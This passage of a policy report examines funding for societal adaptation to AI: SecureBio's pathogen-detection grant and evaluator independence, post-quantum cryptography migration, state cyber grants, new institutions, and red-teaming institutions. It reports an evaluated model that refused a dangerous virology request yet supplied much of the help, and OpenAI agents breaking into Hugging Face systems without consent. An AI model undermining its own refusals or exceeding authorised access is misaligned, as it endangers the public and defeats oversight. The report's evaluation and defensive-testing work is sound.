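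OpenAI grouped its 14 policy projects under economic opportunity and resilience, but neither heading matches adaptation. Three of the five resilience projects clearly qualify as adaptation. The Institute for Security and Technology is working out how to classify and respond to incidents involving AI that improves itself without human control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is studying how countries can legally share information about AI and biological threats, and the Council on Strategic Risks is studying how to train national-security staff. The other two mainly apply AI to government, by simulating how households would respond to policies and by assessing the quality of parliamentary oversight in South Korea.

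Five of the nine economic projects also count as adaptation, because they prepare for job losses or lower tax revenue. For example, the Progressive Policy Institute is designing a form of remedy, insurance that would pay out when a whole occupation changes. A project on wider ownership of AI and other assets is harder to classify. The remaining three deal with energy for data centres, AI in mathematics and an AI system for Brazilian hospitals. By this count, eight of the 14 are clearly for adaptation.

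Humanity AI excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI, promote particular AI tools, or do research without community action, so it would probably reject many projects that the other funds support. Its examples of projects it would fund include teachers setting guidelines for AI in schools and workers organising for enforceable standards on AI at work. Both would count as adaptation if they prevented harmful uses. The call also covers some AI development, in the form of new datasets and AI systems that communities control.

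### The SecureBio grant

The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio is larger than the Societal Resilience Fund, the policy programme and Humanity AI's open call combined. It pays for one technical project with targets that outsiders can understand, so it shows more clearly what adaptation funding buys.

SecureBio's Detection team is building an early-warning system for pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones. Standard laboratory tests look for known genetic sequences, so an attacker could design a virus that no existing test would detect. The team instead uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample without a target chosen in advance. Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen Agnostic Biothreat Detection RFP* explains that this makes it possible to detect and describe any pathogen present.

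The team collects wastewater and nasal swabs, which contain fragments of DNA and RNA from people, bacteria, viruses and anything else that got into the samples. A machine reads the fragments, and software flags suspicious ones, such as those that seem engineered. An AI system then helps analyse what the software flagged.

SecureBio set three targets for the year after the grant:

- cutting the time from taking a sample to having a usable result from fourteen days to three
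- reading an average of 80 billion read pairs a week (a read pair is the genetic code from both ends of one fragment)
- taking nasal swabs in three more cities

The value of the faster results depends on how quickly the disease spreads. If infections doubled every four days and 1,000 people were infected when the team took its sample, there would be about 1,700 infections after three days and about 11,300 after fourteen. Health authorities would face a much smaller outbreak if they acted on the faster result.

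If infections doubled only every two months, as they might with a virus that causes no symptoms for years, the extra 11 days would increase them by only about 14%. For such a slow disease, how rare the infection can be when the system first detects it matters more, and the throughput target helps with that. If one fragment in ten billion came from the new virus, 80 billion read pairs would include about eight such fragments. With a tenth of that throughput, the team would probably see one or none.

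The targets look achievable. Most of the time savings should come from better transport, automated sample preparation and faster data processing, which need little new research. The laboratory has the equipment to process more than 80 samples a week. It has been running well below capacity because the materials cost too much, a problem that more money can solve directly.

The team also plans to check that the system doesn't consistently miss any class of virus, and to have its own staff and outside consultants try to evade it. These tests could matter more than the three headline targets, because a fast system that misses an engineered virus would give false reassurance.

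Even if SecureBio meets every target, the country will not have a full early-warning system. The three days begin when someone takes the sample, so they don't include the time a disease spreads before enough of it reaches the sewers to be detected. The grant also doesn't pay for vaccines, masks or the officials who would have to respond to an alarm. SecureBio presents the project as a demonstration and expects that robustly protecting a whole country would require far more money. It hopes to show governments and other funders what such a system would cost and deliver.

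### Whether a recipient can stay independent

SecureBio has a second team that tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio therefore receives money from the Foundation, whose wealth depends on a company it evaluates. A 1% fall in the Foundation's $167 billion of OpenAI holdings would be a loss of $1.67 billion, nearly 100 times the SecureBio grant. One critical evaluation is unlikely to cause such a fall, but the Foundation has a financial interest in good news about OpenAI.

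The OpenAI Foundation and the company also share most of their directors. In January 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). When Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the state required at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The Foundation met this condition in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring, notes that the other nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards.

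SecureBio has several protections against pressure from its funder. Its two teams have separate leaders, budgets and goals. The Foundation restricted its grant to Detection, so SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account. Restrictions usually limit a recipient's freedom, but this one also keeps the team that evaluates models from depending on the grant. The agreement does not limit what SecureBio can publish about OpenAI or any other company.

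SecureBio's own rules require its evaluation team to disclose who paid for each assessment and to refuse funding that depends on the results. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot take out unfavourable findings.

These protections have had one real test, in April 2026, when the evaluation team assessed an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published its findings while the Foundation was still considering the grant. SecureBio found that the model outscored every human expert who had taken its test of practical virology. On some tasks the model refused a dangerous request but then gave much of the help anyway. In one case, it declined to recommend a protein design tool for a risky purpose, then named several suitable ones.

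The evaluation also described the model's refusals as "relatively robust" in open-ended conversations, and OpenAI had switched off its separate content filters for the test, so the public version may have been safer. Still, the evaluation contained findings that a grant applicant might have preferred to leave out or delay, which is good evidence that the pending grant did not silence the team. It is weaker evidence about subtler effects, such as gentler wording, because there is no report by a team without a grant at stake to compare it with.

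The head of the Detection team thinks such a gradual drift towards generosity is the main danger. He also considers other ties between evaluators and companies more worrying than this grant. OpenAI paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation and decides which outside groups can test its models and for how long. SecureBio had one week to test GPT-5.5. An evaluator that upset the company could lose access to the next model, and separating teams would not prevent that. A law giving qualified evaluators a right of access would help more than any rule about grants.

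The grant's short length is another weakness, since SecureBio may need the Foundation again when the project ends after about a year. One critic argued that several years of funding would have been a better sign of independence, and the head of Detection replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was longer. According to its *SecureBio — General Support*, it gave SecureBio $4 million over three years without tying the money to one project. This was only about $1.3 million a year, but SecureBio could plan further ahead and decide how to spend the money.

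Refusing the Foundation's money would have solved only part of the problem. The head of Detection estimates that doing without OpenAI-linked funding would have delayed the work by about six months. He thinks fundraising would have been extremely hard if they had also gone without money from other AI companies' staff and from Coefficient Giving. Realistically, an organisation like SecureBio often has to choose between AI-linked funders, so having several may be its best protection.

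### What outside critics say

Many critics are more concerned about the Foundation as a whole than about any single grant. Orson Aguilar is a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he asked whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts the Foundation with California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. When those insurers became for-profit companies, the state made sure their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate boards.

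The Foundation also chooses how much to give away. Most large American foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such duty. For holdings of $167 billion, 5% would be about $8.4 billion a year, more than eight times the $1 billion in grants it recently approved. OpenAI argues that the Foundation will have more to give as the company grows. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the shares, but not for having the two boards overlap.

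During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, for their internal communications. Some of the nonprofits saw this as intimidation. But PICO California, a community organising network in the same coalition, received $450,000 from the People-First fund. PICO's director said the grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and the group plans to keep campaigning. The Foundation does fund some of its critics, although the subpoenas may discourage others from speaking up.

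Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, estimates in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, far more than Microsoft or Google. He doesn't tell newsrooms to refuse the money, but he warns that it could stop at any time, as Facebook's did. He advises them to tell readers when an AI company has paid for a tool, even through another organisation, and to spend more on holding AI companies to account.

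His advice would also suit resilience organisations. Disclosure takes little effort and lets other people judge the work. Planning for the money to stop is harder for a laboratory than for a newsroom, because a monitoring system is of little use if it shuts down before the outbreak it was built to detect.

### Whether protection encourages risk

Another objection is that successful grants might make OpenAI less careful. People sometimes take more risks when somebody else has reduced the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. If OpenAI expects society to detect an engineered virus quickly, it might put less effort into stopping its models from helping to make one.

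The head of SecureBio's Detection team accepts that early detection probably does make companies less careful about their safeguards, but he thinks the effect is small. He points out that companies also have legal, reputational and moral reasons to maintain their safeguards, and that early detection would prevent only part of the damage from one kind of biological attack. He also argues that if protecting people were harmful because it made companies careless, it would be good to make the world more dangerous to frighten them, which he considers absurd.

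One critic replied that OpenAI was already reckless, so these pressures were clearly not enough. The head of Detection largely agreed, but offered a different defence. He argued that if commercial competition is already pushing the company to move as fast as it can, a grant for virus detection can hardly make it go faster. His argument is persuasive for this grant but less so for decisions about particular safeguards, because a company that is racing overall may still be undecided about whether a certain filter is worth adding.

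Whether better detection reduces expected harm depends on how much companies loosen their safeguards in response, compared with how much protection society gains. Even a slight loosening could cancel the benefit, because the benefit may be small too. If better detection reduced the average damage from an attack by 10%, expected harm would return to its original level if looser safeguards made attacks about 11% more frequent. If it reduced the damage by only 1%, an increase in attacks of about 1% would be enough.

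Exaggerating what a grant has achieved is therefore a bigger risk than the grant itself. A developer reacts to the protection it believes exists, so an announcement that oversells a pilot project could lead it to weaken its safeguards when the project has added little safety. SecureBio helps reduce this risk by being open about the limits of its system. The risk would grow if early warning, vaccines and protective equipment all became good enough for a developer to argue seriously that its safeguards were no longer needed.

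The grant could also give OpenAI political cover. When politicians ask what it is doing about biological risks, OpenAI could point to the grant and so avoid stricter rules, even if it changes nothing about its models. The head of Detection calls this his largest concern about the grant. He notes that the Foundation could have bought better publicity by paying for museum tickets or rebuilding schools, since many people regard engineered pandemics as science fiction. This suggests that publicity was not the main motive, but the grant could provide cover even if nobody intended it to.

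In 2024, Microsoft presented the $2 million Societal Resilience Fund as fulfilling voluntary commitments that it and OpenAI had made to the White House and in an industry agreement on elections. There is nothing wrong with that, but the fund was a very cheap way for two such large companies to show that they were acting. Lawmakers can judge a developer's safeguards separately from its donations, and ask what a grant has achieved before giving anyone credit for it.

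## Strengthening public bodies and founding new ones

Independent organisations can use grants to show that a protective measure works, but a public body usually has to put it into general use. For example, SecureBio may detect a new virus in a city's sewage, but only a health authority can order schools to close. A funder who wants to protect a whole country can pay an existing public body to adapt, or found a new one.

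Existing bodies have legal powers, trained staff and people who already use their services. A financial regulator can make banks take part in simulated attacks, and a tax office can reach every employer in the country. But work on AI has to compete with everything else these bodies do, and their pay scales may put off the specialists they need. A new body can concentrate on one problem and recruit for it, but it starts without powers, data or a reputation.

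### A test for choosing

To decide between strengthening an existing body and founding a new one, a funder can ask who would be held responsible if the harm happened. If criminals shut down a hospital, its managers and the health ministry would be, so a funder should help them solve the problem. A new body would need their permission to install anything on the hospital's computers. If several agencies are each responsible for part of a problem, they probably need a leader more than they need another agency.

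A new body makes more sense when no existing one is accountable for the problem. Even then, a government can sometimes give the task to an existing agency by law. A separate body is worth its cost if existing agencies would do the job badly even with the money and the legal duty to do it, perhaps because the work crosses national borders or because companies won't tell a regulator about their failures.

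The choice between an existing agency and a new body also depends on how soon the work is needed. Suppose a funder has enough money to pay a team for three years. An existing agency takes six months to hire the team, and its managers then divert 30% of the team's time to other duties, so the funder gets 1.75 years of work. A new body takes a year to set up but spends all its time on the task, so the funder gets two years of work. The new body does more, but it has done none of the work by the end of the first year. If a dangerous AI capability becomes widely available within that year, the agency is the better choice.

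### Replacing vulnerable cryptography

Existing US government bodies are adapting by replacing vulnerable cryptography, a project with a cost estimate and deadlines. Public-key cryptography lets two computers exchange secrets over an open network, and lets a phone check that a software update is genuine. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them, though none is publicly known to exist yet. AI that finds new mathematical weaknesses is another reason to replace the old methods.

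Post-quantum cryptography replaces the mathematical problems behind current encryption with ones that experts believe are hard for both classical and quantum computers. Switching to it counts as adaptation because it protects messages without changing what any AI model can do. But it can't protect messages already copied. A spy agency can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so delay exposes more secrets.

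The Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) put the cost of moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum cryptography at about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, or roughly $650 million a year. Officials called this a rough estimate, based on agencies' own lists of vulnerable systems. It leaves out national security systems, state and local governments, and private companies, so the cost to the whole country would be much higher. A significant part of the money would replace equipment that can't run the new methods, for example because the old ones are built into the hardware.

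In June 2026, the White House shortened the timetable. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) directed civilian agencies to switch their most important systems to the new methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and to those for digital signatures in 2031. Other systems have until 2035. Agencies had 120 days to submit their plans. If they had to spend the whole $7.1 billion in the five years from 2027 to 2031, they would need Congress to approve about $1.4 billion a year, more than double the original rate.

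Agencies can start now because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began preparing long before anyone needed the results. It held its first workshop on the subject in 2015, received 82 proposed methods from cryptographers, and spent years inviting experts to look for flaws in them. Three standards are available:

- **ML-KEM** lets two computers agree on a secret key. It is efficient, and the White House describes it as widely recommended for near-term needs.
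- **ML-DSA** produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.
- **SLH-DSA** also produces signatures, but relies on a different kind of mathematics. It is slower and its signatures are larger, so it is mainly useful as a fallback.

### The calls to move faster

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. It told them to list where they use public-key cryptography, update their network connections and deal with equipment they can't patch (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant methods. The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant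 encryption for national security systems*).

US officials said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, but still asked industry to upgrade quickly. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice to organisations with sensitive data or critical systems, but recommended a measured approach for most others. This caution is sensible because a rushed change can break working systems. For example, two computers may be unable to connect if only one has switched to the new cryptography.

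The same week, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the replacements. The company said that the method doesn't break either standard in practice, but that it was somewhat less confident in their long-term security. Anyone paying for the switch might therefore have to pay for another one later. SLH-DSA is already available as an alternative for signatures, but the White House lists ML-KEM as the only finished standard for exchanging keys and mentions others that may follow.

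Agencies can reduce this risk by using an old cryptographic method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. The White House calls this a complicated stopgap. In the longer term, agencies can build systems that let administrators replace the cryptography by changing a setting, without rewriting the software. Engineers call this cryptographic agility, and the White House requires it for priority systems.

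Agility costs more at the start. As a hypothetical example, suppose it adds $15 million to a $100 million migration and cuts the cost of any second switch from $90 million to $10 million. It would be worth paying for if the chance of needing a second switch were above about 19%. After the December findings, a funder should take that chance more seriously.

Money can't remove every delay. Accredited laboratories must test cryptographic products before agencies can rely on them, and by July 2024 more products were waiting than the testing programme could handle. NIST planned to hire more staff and expand the laboratories, and the total includes that cost. Agencies also need people to search for old cryptography by hand, because automated tools miss some of it.

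Leadership was unclear for a while too. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, recommended that the National Cyber Director coordinate the country's strategy. In August 2025, the director's office told GAO it had no comments. The executive order of June 2026 made the budget office and the National Cyber Director jointly responsible for coordinating the federal migration and required each agency to name someone to lead its own, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). No new agency was necessary, because every federal system already had an owner.

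### Support for state and local cyber defence

Towns, school districts and local utilities also own their systems, but many can't afford to protect them. The main federal response was the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which Congress created in 2021 with up to $1 billion over four years. States had to pass at least 80% of the money on to local governments and reserve part of it for rural areas.

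GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) found that by August 2024, almost two years after the programme's launch, the government had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories. This was less than a third of the $600 million that Congress had authorised for the first two years. The money was for 839 projects, an average of about $205,000 each:

| Type of project | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
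| Several purposes combined | 333 | $75 million |
| New equipment | 187 | $22 million |
| Monitoring for attacks | 43 | $22 million |
| Risk assessment | 94 | $20 million |
| Training | 69 | $15 million |
| Contractors to plan and run programmes | 34 | $8 million |
| Better log-in security | 43 | $4 million |
| Responding to attacks and recovering | 11 | $1.3 million |

Remedy received very little funding, although some of the combined projects may include it. The low funding may be a mistake, because attackers with new AI tools will sometimes get past even good defences, and a town with tested backups can then restore its services much faster.

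The auditors found that federal agencies had followed the law when reviewing applications, but didn't test whether the projects had prevented any attacks. None of the seven states and territories sampled had progress to report for 2023, because they hadn't submitted projects or hadn't spent the money. The sample is too small to represent the country, but it suggests that the programme started slowly.

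The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program expired in September 2025. *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives advanced a bill to extend it to 2033, but the Senate did not. In June 2026, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million for one year. *States to Congress* (StateTech Magazine, 2026) reported that technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November. States can still spend what they received earlier, but they can't plan on getting more.

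At the same time, local governments also lost the free monitoring and other help that the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) had given to 18,000 organisations, including public hospitals, utilities and schools. Its warnings are a public good that no single town would pay for.

In March 2025, the federal government announced a $10 million cut to the centre (Route Fifty, *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*, 2025). The nonprofit that runs it, the Center for Internet Security, spent more than $1 million a month to keep the services running (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*). The remaining federal agreement ended on 30 September, and the centre began charging for membership. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) said the agreement had reached its planned end and offered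 local governments access to grants, free tools and expert advice instead, but the main grant programme for their cybersecurity expired the same day.

For a time, states couldn't use their grants to pay the new fees. In a letter to the Homeland Security Secretary, Senator Mark Warner (2026) cited grant rules from August 2025 that barred spending on the centre. States can now use the grants for membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*.

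In June 2026, Warner proposed giving the centre $50 million a year and trying to win back the members it had lost (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This would double the earlier federal contribution, according to StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026), so the earlier contribution was about $25 million a year. That is about $1,400 for each of the 18,000 organisations, too little for any town to hire a security specialist. Fees may keep the centre open, but they are likely to exclude some of the small organisations that need it most, and when an organisation leaves, the centre loses information that could have helped warn the others.

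### Why money can go unspent

To benefit from a cybersecurity grant, a local government has to apply for it, find money for the local contribution, choose a supplier, install the equipment and keep it running. A small town may have only one computer technician, who also handles routine repairs. GAO found in 2023 that smaller governments often lack staff who know how to write grant applications, according to *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences* (Murakami, 2023).

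GAO's interviews for its 2025 audit revealed similar problems. Officials from eight of nine states and territories had trouble with their first applications. In one, the grants specialist left, and the federal system allowed only one person to submit the forms. Six also struggled with the local contribution, which was 10% of a project's cost in the first year and due to rise to 40% in the fourth. One official said small towns might have to choose between cybersecurity and paving roads.

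Suppose a town wins a $200,000 grant for security equipment that takes 400 hours to choose and install. If its technician can spare five hours a week, the work will take about 80 weeks, much longer than the recent adaptation window for hacking. Doubling the grant would make the delay worse because the technician would have more equipment to install. The town would get more protection from a shared state team that installs the same equipment in many places.

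Nevada's accounts show how slowly grant money can move. By April 2026, with a November deadline, state agencies had spent about 6% of their share of the 2022 cybersecurity grant, and local governments had spent 18% of theirs (Nevada Office of Emergency Management, 2026). The larger 2023 grant was listed as fully spent, and the office didn't explain the difference. It's risky to blame staffing without more evidence, because the cause might have been a delayed contract or the order in which officials recorded their bills.

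Funders can deal with a staff shortage by paying for people, buying services centrally or keeping the application short. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers utilities subsidised AI tools and training, but a utility still needs somebody with time to use them. A grant for salaries helps only if it lasts long enough to attract good candidates, and a town may be reluctant to hire anyone it can't afford to keep. Seven of the nine officials GAO interviewed worried about sustaining their projects after the programme ended.

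The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation partly avoid this problem in Cities Deliver, their $50 million programme. It gives grants of $500,000 to $2 million to nonprofits that work with city governments, so the city doesn't have to hire the whole team itself. The money would cover 25 to 100 grants. The funders hope to reach up to 100 million residents, which would be 50 cents per resident if they reached them all. Applications closed on 29 November 2026.

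Most of this money will buy better services, and little will go to protection against AI. The Rockefeller Foundation plans to expand earlier projects, including flood alerts in Rio de Janeiro and forecasts of dengue outbreaks in Colombia. Such systems can save lives, and a city that can warn residents about a flood may also be better at warning them about a cyberattack. But a city that relies on AI for its warnings has one more system to protect. The funders could make the programme more useful for adaptation by requiring each project to have a security review and a way to keep working if the AI fails.

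### The UK's research grants

In May 2024, the UK government announced up to £8.5 million for research into how society could withstand the risks of AI. *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives an example of a suitable project: limiting the spread of fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that make them. This is almost exactly the distinction between adaptation and capability-modifying interventions. AISI, which ran the programme, also cited Bernardi and colleagues' paper on adaptation when it invited applications.

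The first phase was worth £4 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. More than 300 groups applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the UK AI Security Institute chose 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Each received a seed grant of up to £200,000. Fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded, about the same share as in the OpenAI Foundation's first open call.

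Judging by their titles and short descriptions, about eight of the 20 projects were clearly about adaptation. The Alan Turing Institute studied how to prevent AI-made disinformation from causing public disorder after a security incident. A team at Queen Mary University of London worked on training for union workers, and a University of Nottingham researcher studied how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Several others were mainly about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether AI agents cooperate or compete in games. That research may be useful, but it mostly helps developers build better systems.

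AISI expected the projects to produce useful findings within 12 months. It has published much more about how it chose them than about what they achieved. Some may have changed how a hospital or a regulator works, but the list of awards isn't enough to tell. A short public report on each project, including the failures, would have cost little and helped other funders decide what to try next.

There is also no clear sign of a second phase. The government had promised to release the other £4.5 million as further phases began. AISI now invites researchers in this field to apply to a different scheme, its Challenge Fund. That may be a reasonable replacement, but it doesn't show what happened to the remaining money.

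The later phases mattered because the first was only meant to explore the problem. The UK AI Security Institute wanted it to give an initial understanding of the risks, build a community of researchers and identify measures to promote later. A seed grant can pay for designing a better way to investigate incidents, but a hospital or regulator then has to adopt it. Without money for that step, good research may go unused.

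### A new team in an existing institution

AISI has also set up a Societal Resilience team, which monitors how people use advanced AI in different settings and gives the UK government risk assessments. The team is a compromise between strengthening an existing body and founding a new one, because it has a new task but uses AISI's staff, government contacts and technical knowledge.

The team began with four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. AISI chose these problems because they could cause serious harm soon and it thought it could track and reduce them. The team collects data on AI use, runs experiments with users, and studies which groups are most at risk and how a small failure could spread. It also tests possible solutions and pays outside researchers through the Challenge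 Fund.

These tasks cover most of the resilience cycle, but others must carry out the response. If the team finds that AI is making bank fraud worse, the banks, the police and the financial regulator have to act. The team can advise them, and its place inside government should make them more likely to listen, but it has no power to give them orders.

One way to judge the team is to count how often other bodies change something because of its work. It may not need powers of its own if regulators regularly act on its warnings, but hiring more research staff won't help much if regulators ignore the team.

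### Three institutions that lasted

Earlier technologies and disasters led people to found new bodies for problems that nobody owned. Three of them worked in very different ways:

| | Underwriters Laboratories | CERT Coordination Center | CEPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1894 | 1988 | 2017 |
| Prompted by | Electrical fires | The Morris worm | The West African Ebola epidemic |
| First paid for by | Fire insurers | US Defense Department | Governments and foundations |
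| Influence came from | Insurers and inspectors who relied on its tests | Trust, and its ability to publish flaws | Conditions attached to its money |
| Later paid for by | Fees from manufacturers | Mostly government contracts | Repeated rounds of donations |

**Underwriters Laboratories** was founded in response to the fire risk from early electric wiring. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect installations around the time of the 1893 World's Fair, and persuaded insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory. The insurers wanted honest results because they covered fire losses. The laboratory couldn't ban a product, but insurers and local inspectors came to rely on its mark, so manufacturers had a strong reason to get it.

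Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' support for Underwriters Laboratories. The fees made the laboratory financially secure but created a conflict of interest, since a tester may be reluctant to fail products from the companies that pay it. AI evaluators that take money from developers have the same problem. Underwriters Laboratories had some protection because its mark would have lost its value if approved products kept catching fire. With AI, it can take much longer to discover that a test was too lenient, and the harm is harder to trace.

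**The CERT Coordination Center** began after a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disrupted thousands of computers in November 1988. Experts at different universities worked out how to stop it, but they had no central place to share what they knew. Within weeks, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, set up the centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centre could start quickly because the institute already had staff, offices and a government contract.

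The centre couldn't order a company to fix its software. Researchers reported flaws to it in confidence, and it passed them on to the companies responsible. It later adopted a policy of normally publishing a flaw after 45 days, whether or not the company had a fix, which gave companies a reason to act. Other countries and many large firms copied the idea of a computer emergency team. In 2003, the US government set up its own national team, but the original centre continued its research and coordination.

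**CEPI**, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, pays for vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people. Scientists had developed a promising vaccine about a decade earlier, but companies had little commercial reason to take it through human trials. Norway, Germany, Japan, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust launched CEPI with $460 million so that such vaccines would be further developed before the next emergency.

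CEPI influences companies through its contracts, which can require them to share results or make a vaccine available to poorer countries. It was funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020, weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But its contracts didn't stop rich countries from buying most of the early doses. CEPI also has to keep raising money from donors. It sought $3.5 billion for the five years from 2022, and governments and foundations pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit.

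These bodies succeeded, but many others have closed or achieved little, so copying their design doesn't guarantee the same result. In each case, somebody agreed to pay after a fire, a worm or an epidemic had already done visible damage. A funder preparing for a new AI capability may have to act before it causes any.

### What an AI adaptation body would need

A new body could collect confidential reports of AI failures and near misses from every sector and warn others who might have the same problem. Without one, a bank's regulator might learn that an AI agent had made dangerous mistakes with payment records, while a hospital using the same agent for prescriptions heard nothing. Nobody would be responsible for passing the warning on, because each regulator would cover only its own sector.

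Such a body would need to give people a reason to cooperate. Insurers could make reporting a condition of cover, much as they once gave manufacturers a reason to have their wiring tested. Governments could require reporting from companies that sell AI to public services. The body could also publish a warning after a fixed time, as the CERT Coordination Center does, though it would need exceptions where publication would help attackers more than defenders.

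It would also need somebody to act on its warnings. Before opening, it could agree with regulators, hospitals and utilities on who would receive each kind of report and how quickly they would respond. Small organisations would need practical help as well as warnings, for the same reason that grants can go unspent in small towns.

The cost could be modest. At $250,000 a person, including equipment and overheads, a team of 40 would cost $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years, the same as the budget for Cities Deliver. Five years of guaranteed funding would give the team time to build trust. Companies would not discuss their flaws with the CERT Coordination Center until they trusted it.

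A permanent endowment would offer more independence. If the body could safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it would need $250 million to cover the same costs. This is a large sum for most donors, but only about 0.15% of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. A donor that gave the money outright, with no seat on the board, couldn't threaten to withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The endowment would have to be in cash or a broad mix of investments, because holding OpenAI shares would create a conflict of interest.

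An endowed body never has to ask for money, so it can carry on after it has stopped being useful. A review every five years, by outsiders with the power to move the money to another organisation, would reduce that risk. The body could start inside a university or an existing safety agency, as the CERT Coordination Center did, and become independent later if companies or other countries didn't trust its host.

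## Red-teaming society: testing institutions before attackers do

Red-teaming society means staging a failure, with permission and without real damage, to find a weakness before an attacker does. The test can involve a bank, an election office, a DNA supplier's screening software or a group of pensioners. Bodies that collect incident reports, by contrast, learn from failures after they happen.

When AI developers say "red-teaming", they usually mean testing a model, for example by checking whether a chatbot will write a fraudulent email. Red-teaming society means assuming that criminals already have such an email, and testing how many people click the link and whether their banks stop the payment. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same distinction in cybersecurity, between measuring a model's ability to support an attack and measuring how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to one.

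Test results for an institution can stay useful for longer than test results for a model. A model test goes out of date when the developer releases a new version. But if a bank's staff approve payments because they recognise a voice on the phone, the bank is vulnerable to voice cloning whichever company's model the attacker uses.

### Violet teaming

In 2023, Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had helped OpenAI test GPT-4 before its release, proposed violet teaming. A team works out how an AI system could harm an institution or a public good, then uses the same system to build a defence. The name combines red and blue, the traditional security terms for attackers and defenders. In the Berkman Klein Center's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023), Ovadya called for finding ways to "use the technology itself to protect people from it" and for giving access to the people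 who build such protection.

Suppose a new model could flood a public consultation with thousands of fake comments. Under violet teaming, the agency running the consultation would get the model early and use it to build a filter. Anthropic did something similar for software when it restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders.

Bernardi and colleagues take a broader view of what to test and how to respond, including with defences that don't use AI. Their suggestions include drills for restarting a power grid after an attack, and red-teaming the procedures people use to audit important AI decisions. The UK AI Security Institute also cited Ovadya's proposal when it launched its research grants. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, a guide for applicants to the grants, suggests borrowing stress tests and simulations from finance, epidemiology and climate science. It notes that scenario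 exercises for advanced AI have lacked the numerical models that climate scientists use.

### From threat model to retest

A complete test has seven steps. Imagine that a state wants to know whether its local election offices could cope with AI-cloned voices:

1. The testers write a threat model, which sets out who might attack, how, and what harm would follow. In this case, a caller imitates the state's chief election official and tells local staff to close a polling place early.
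2. They get written permission from the officials responsible, and agree on limits. For example, they will call only during a rehearsal, when no real voter could lose a vote.
3. They carry out the simulated attack by calling 40 offices.
4. They measure the result. Staff at 16 offices start to follow the instruction, and staff at the other 24 check it first.
5. They report privately to the state and the 40 offices.
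6. The state repairs the weakness, perhaps by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they change any polling arrangements.
7. The testers try again with a different voice and a different false instruction. This time staff at four offices follow it.

Without the last two steps, the state would know it had a problem but not whether it had solved it. The new attack also needs to differ from the old one, or staff may simply recognise the script.

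Limits matter even more if testers use AI agents as attackers. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in any test.

### A test of DNA screening

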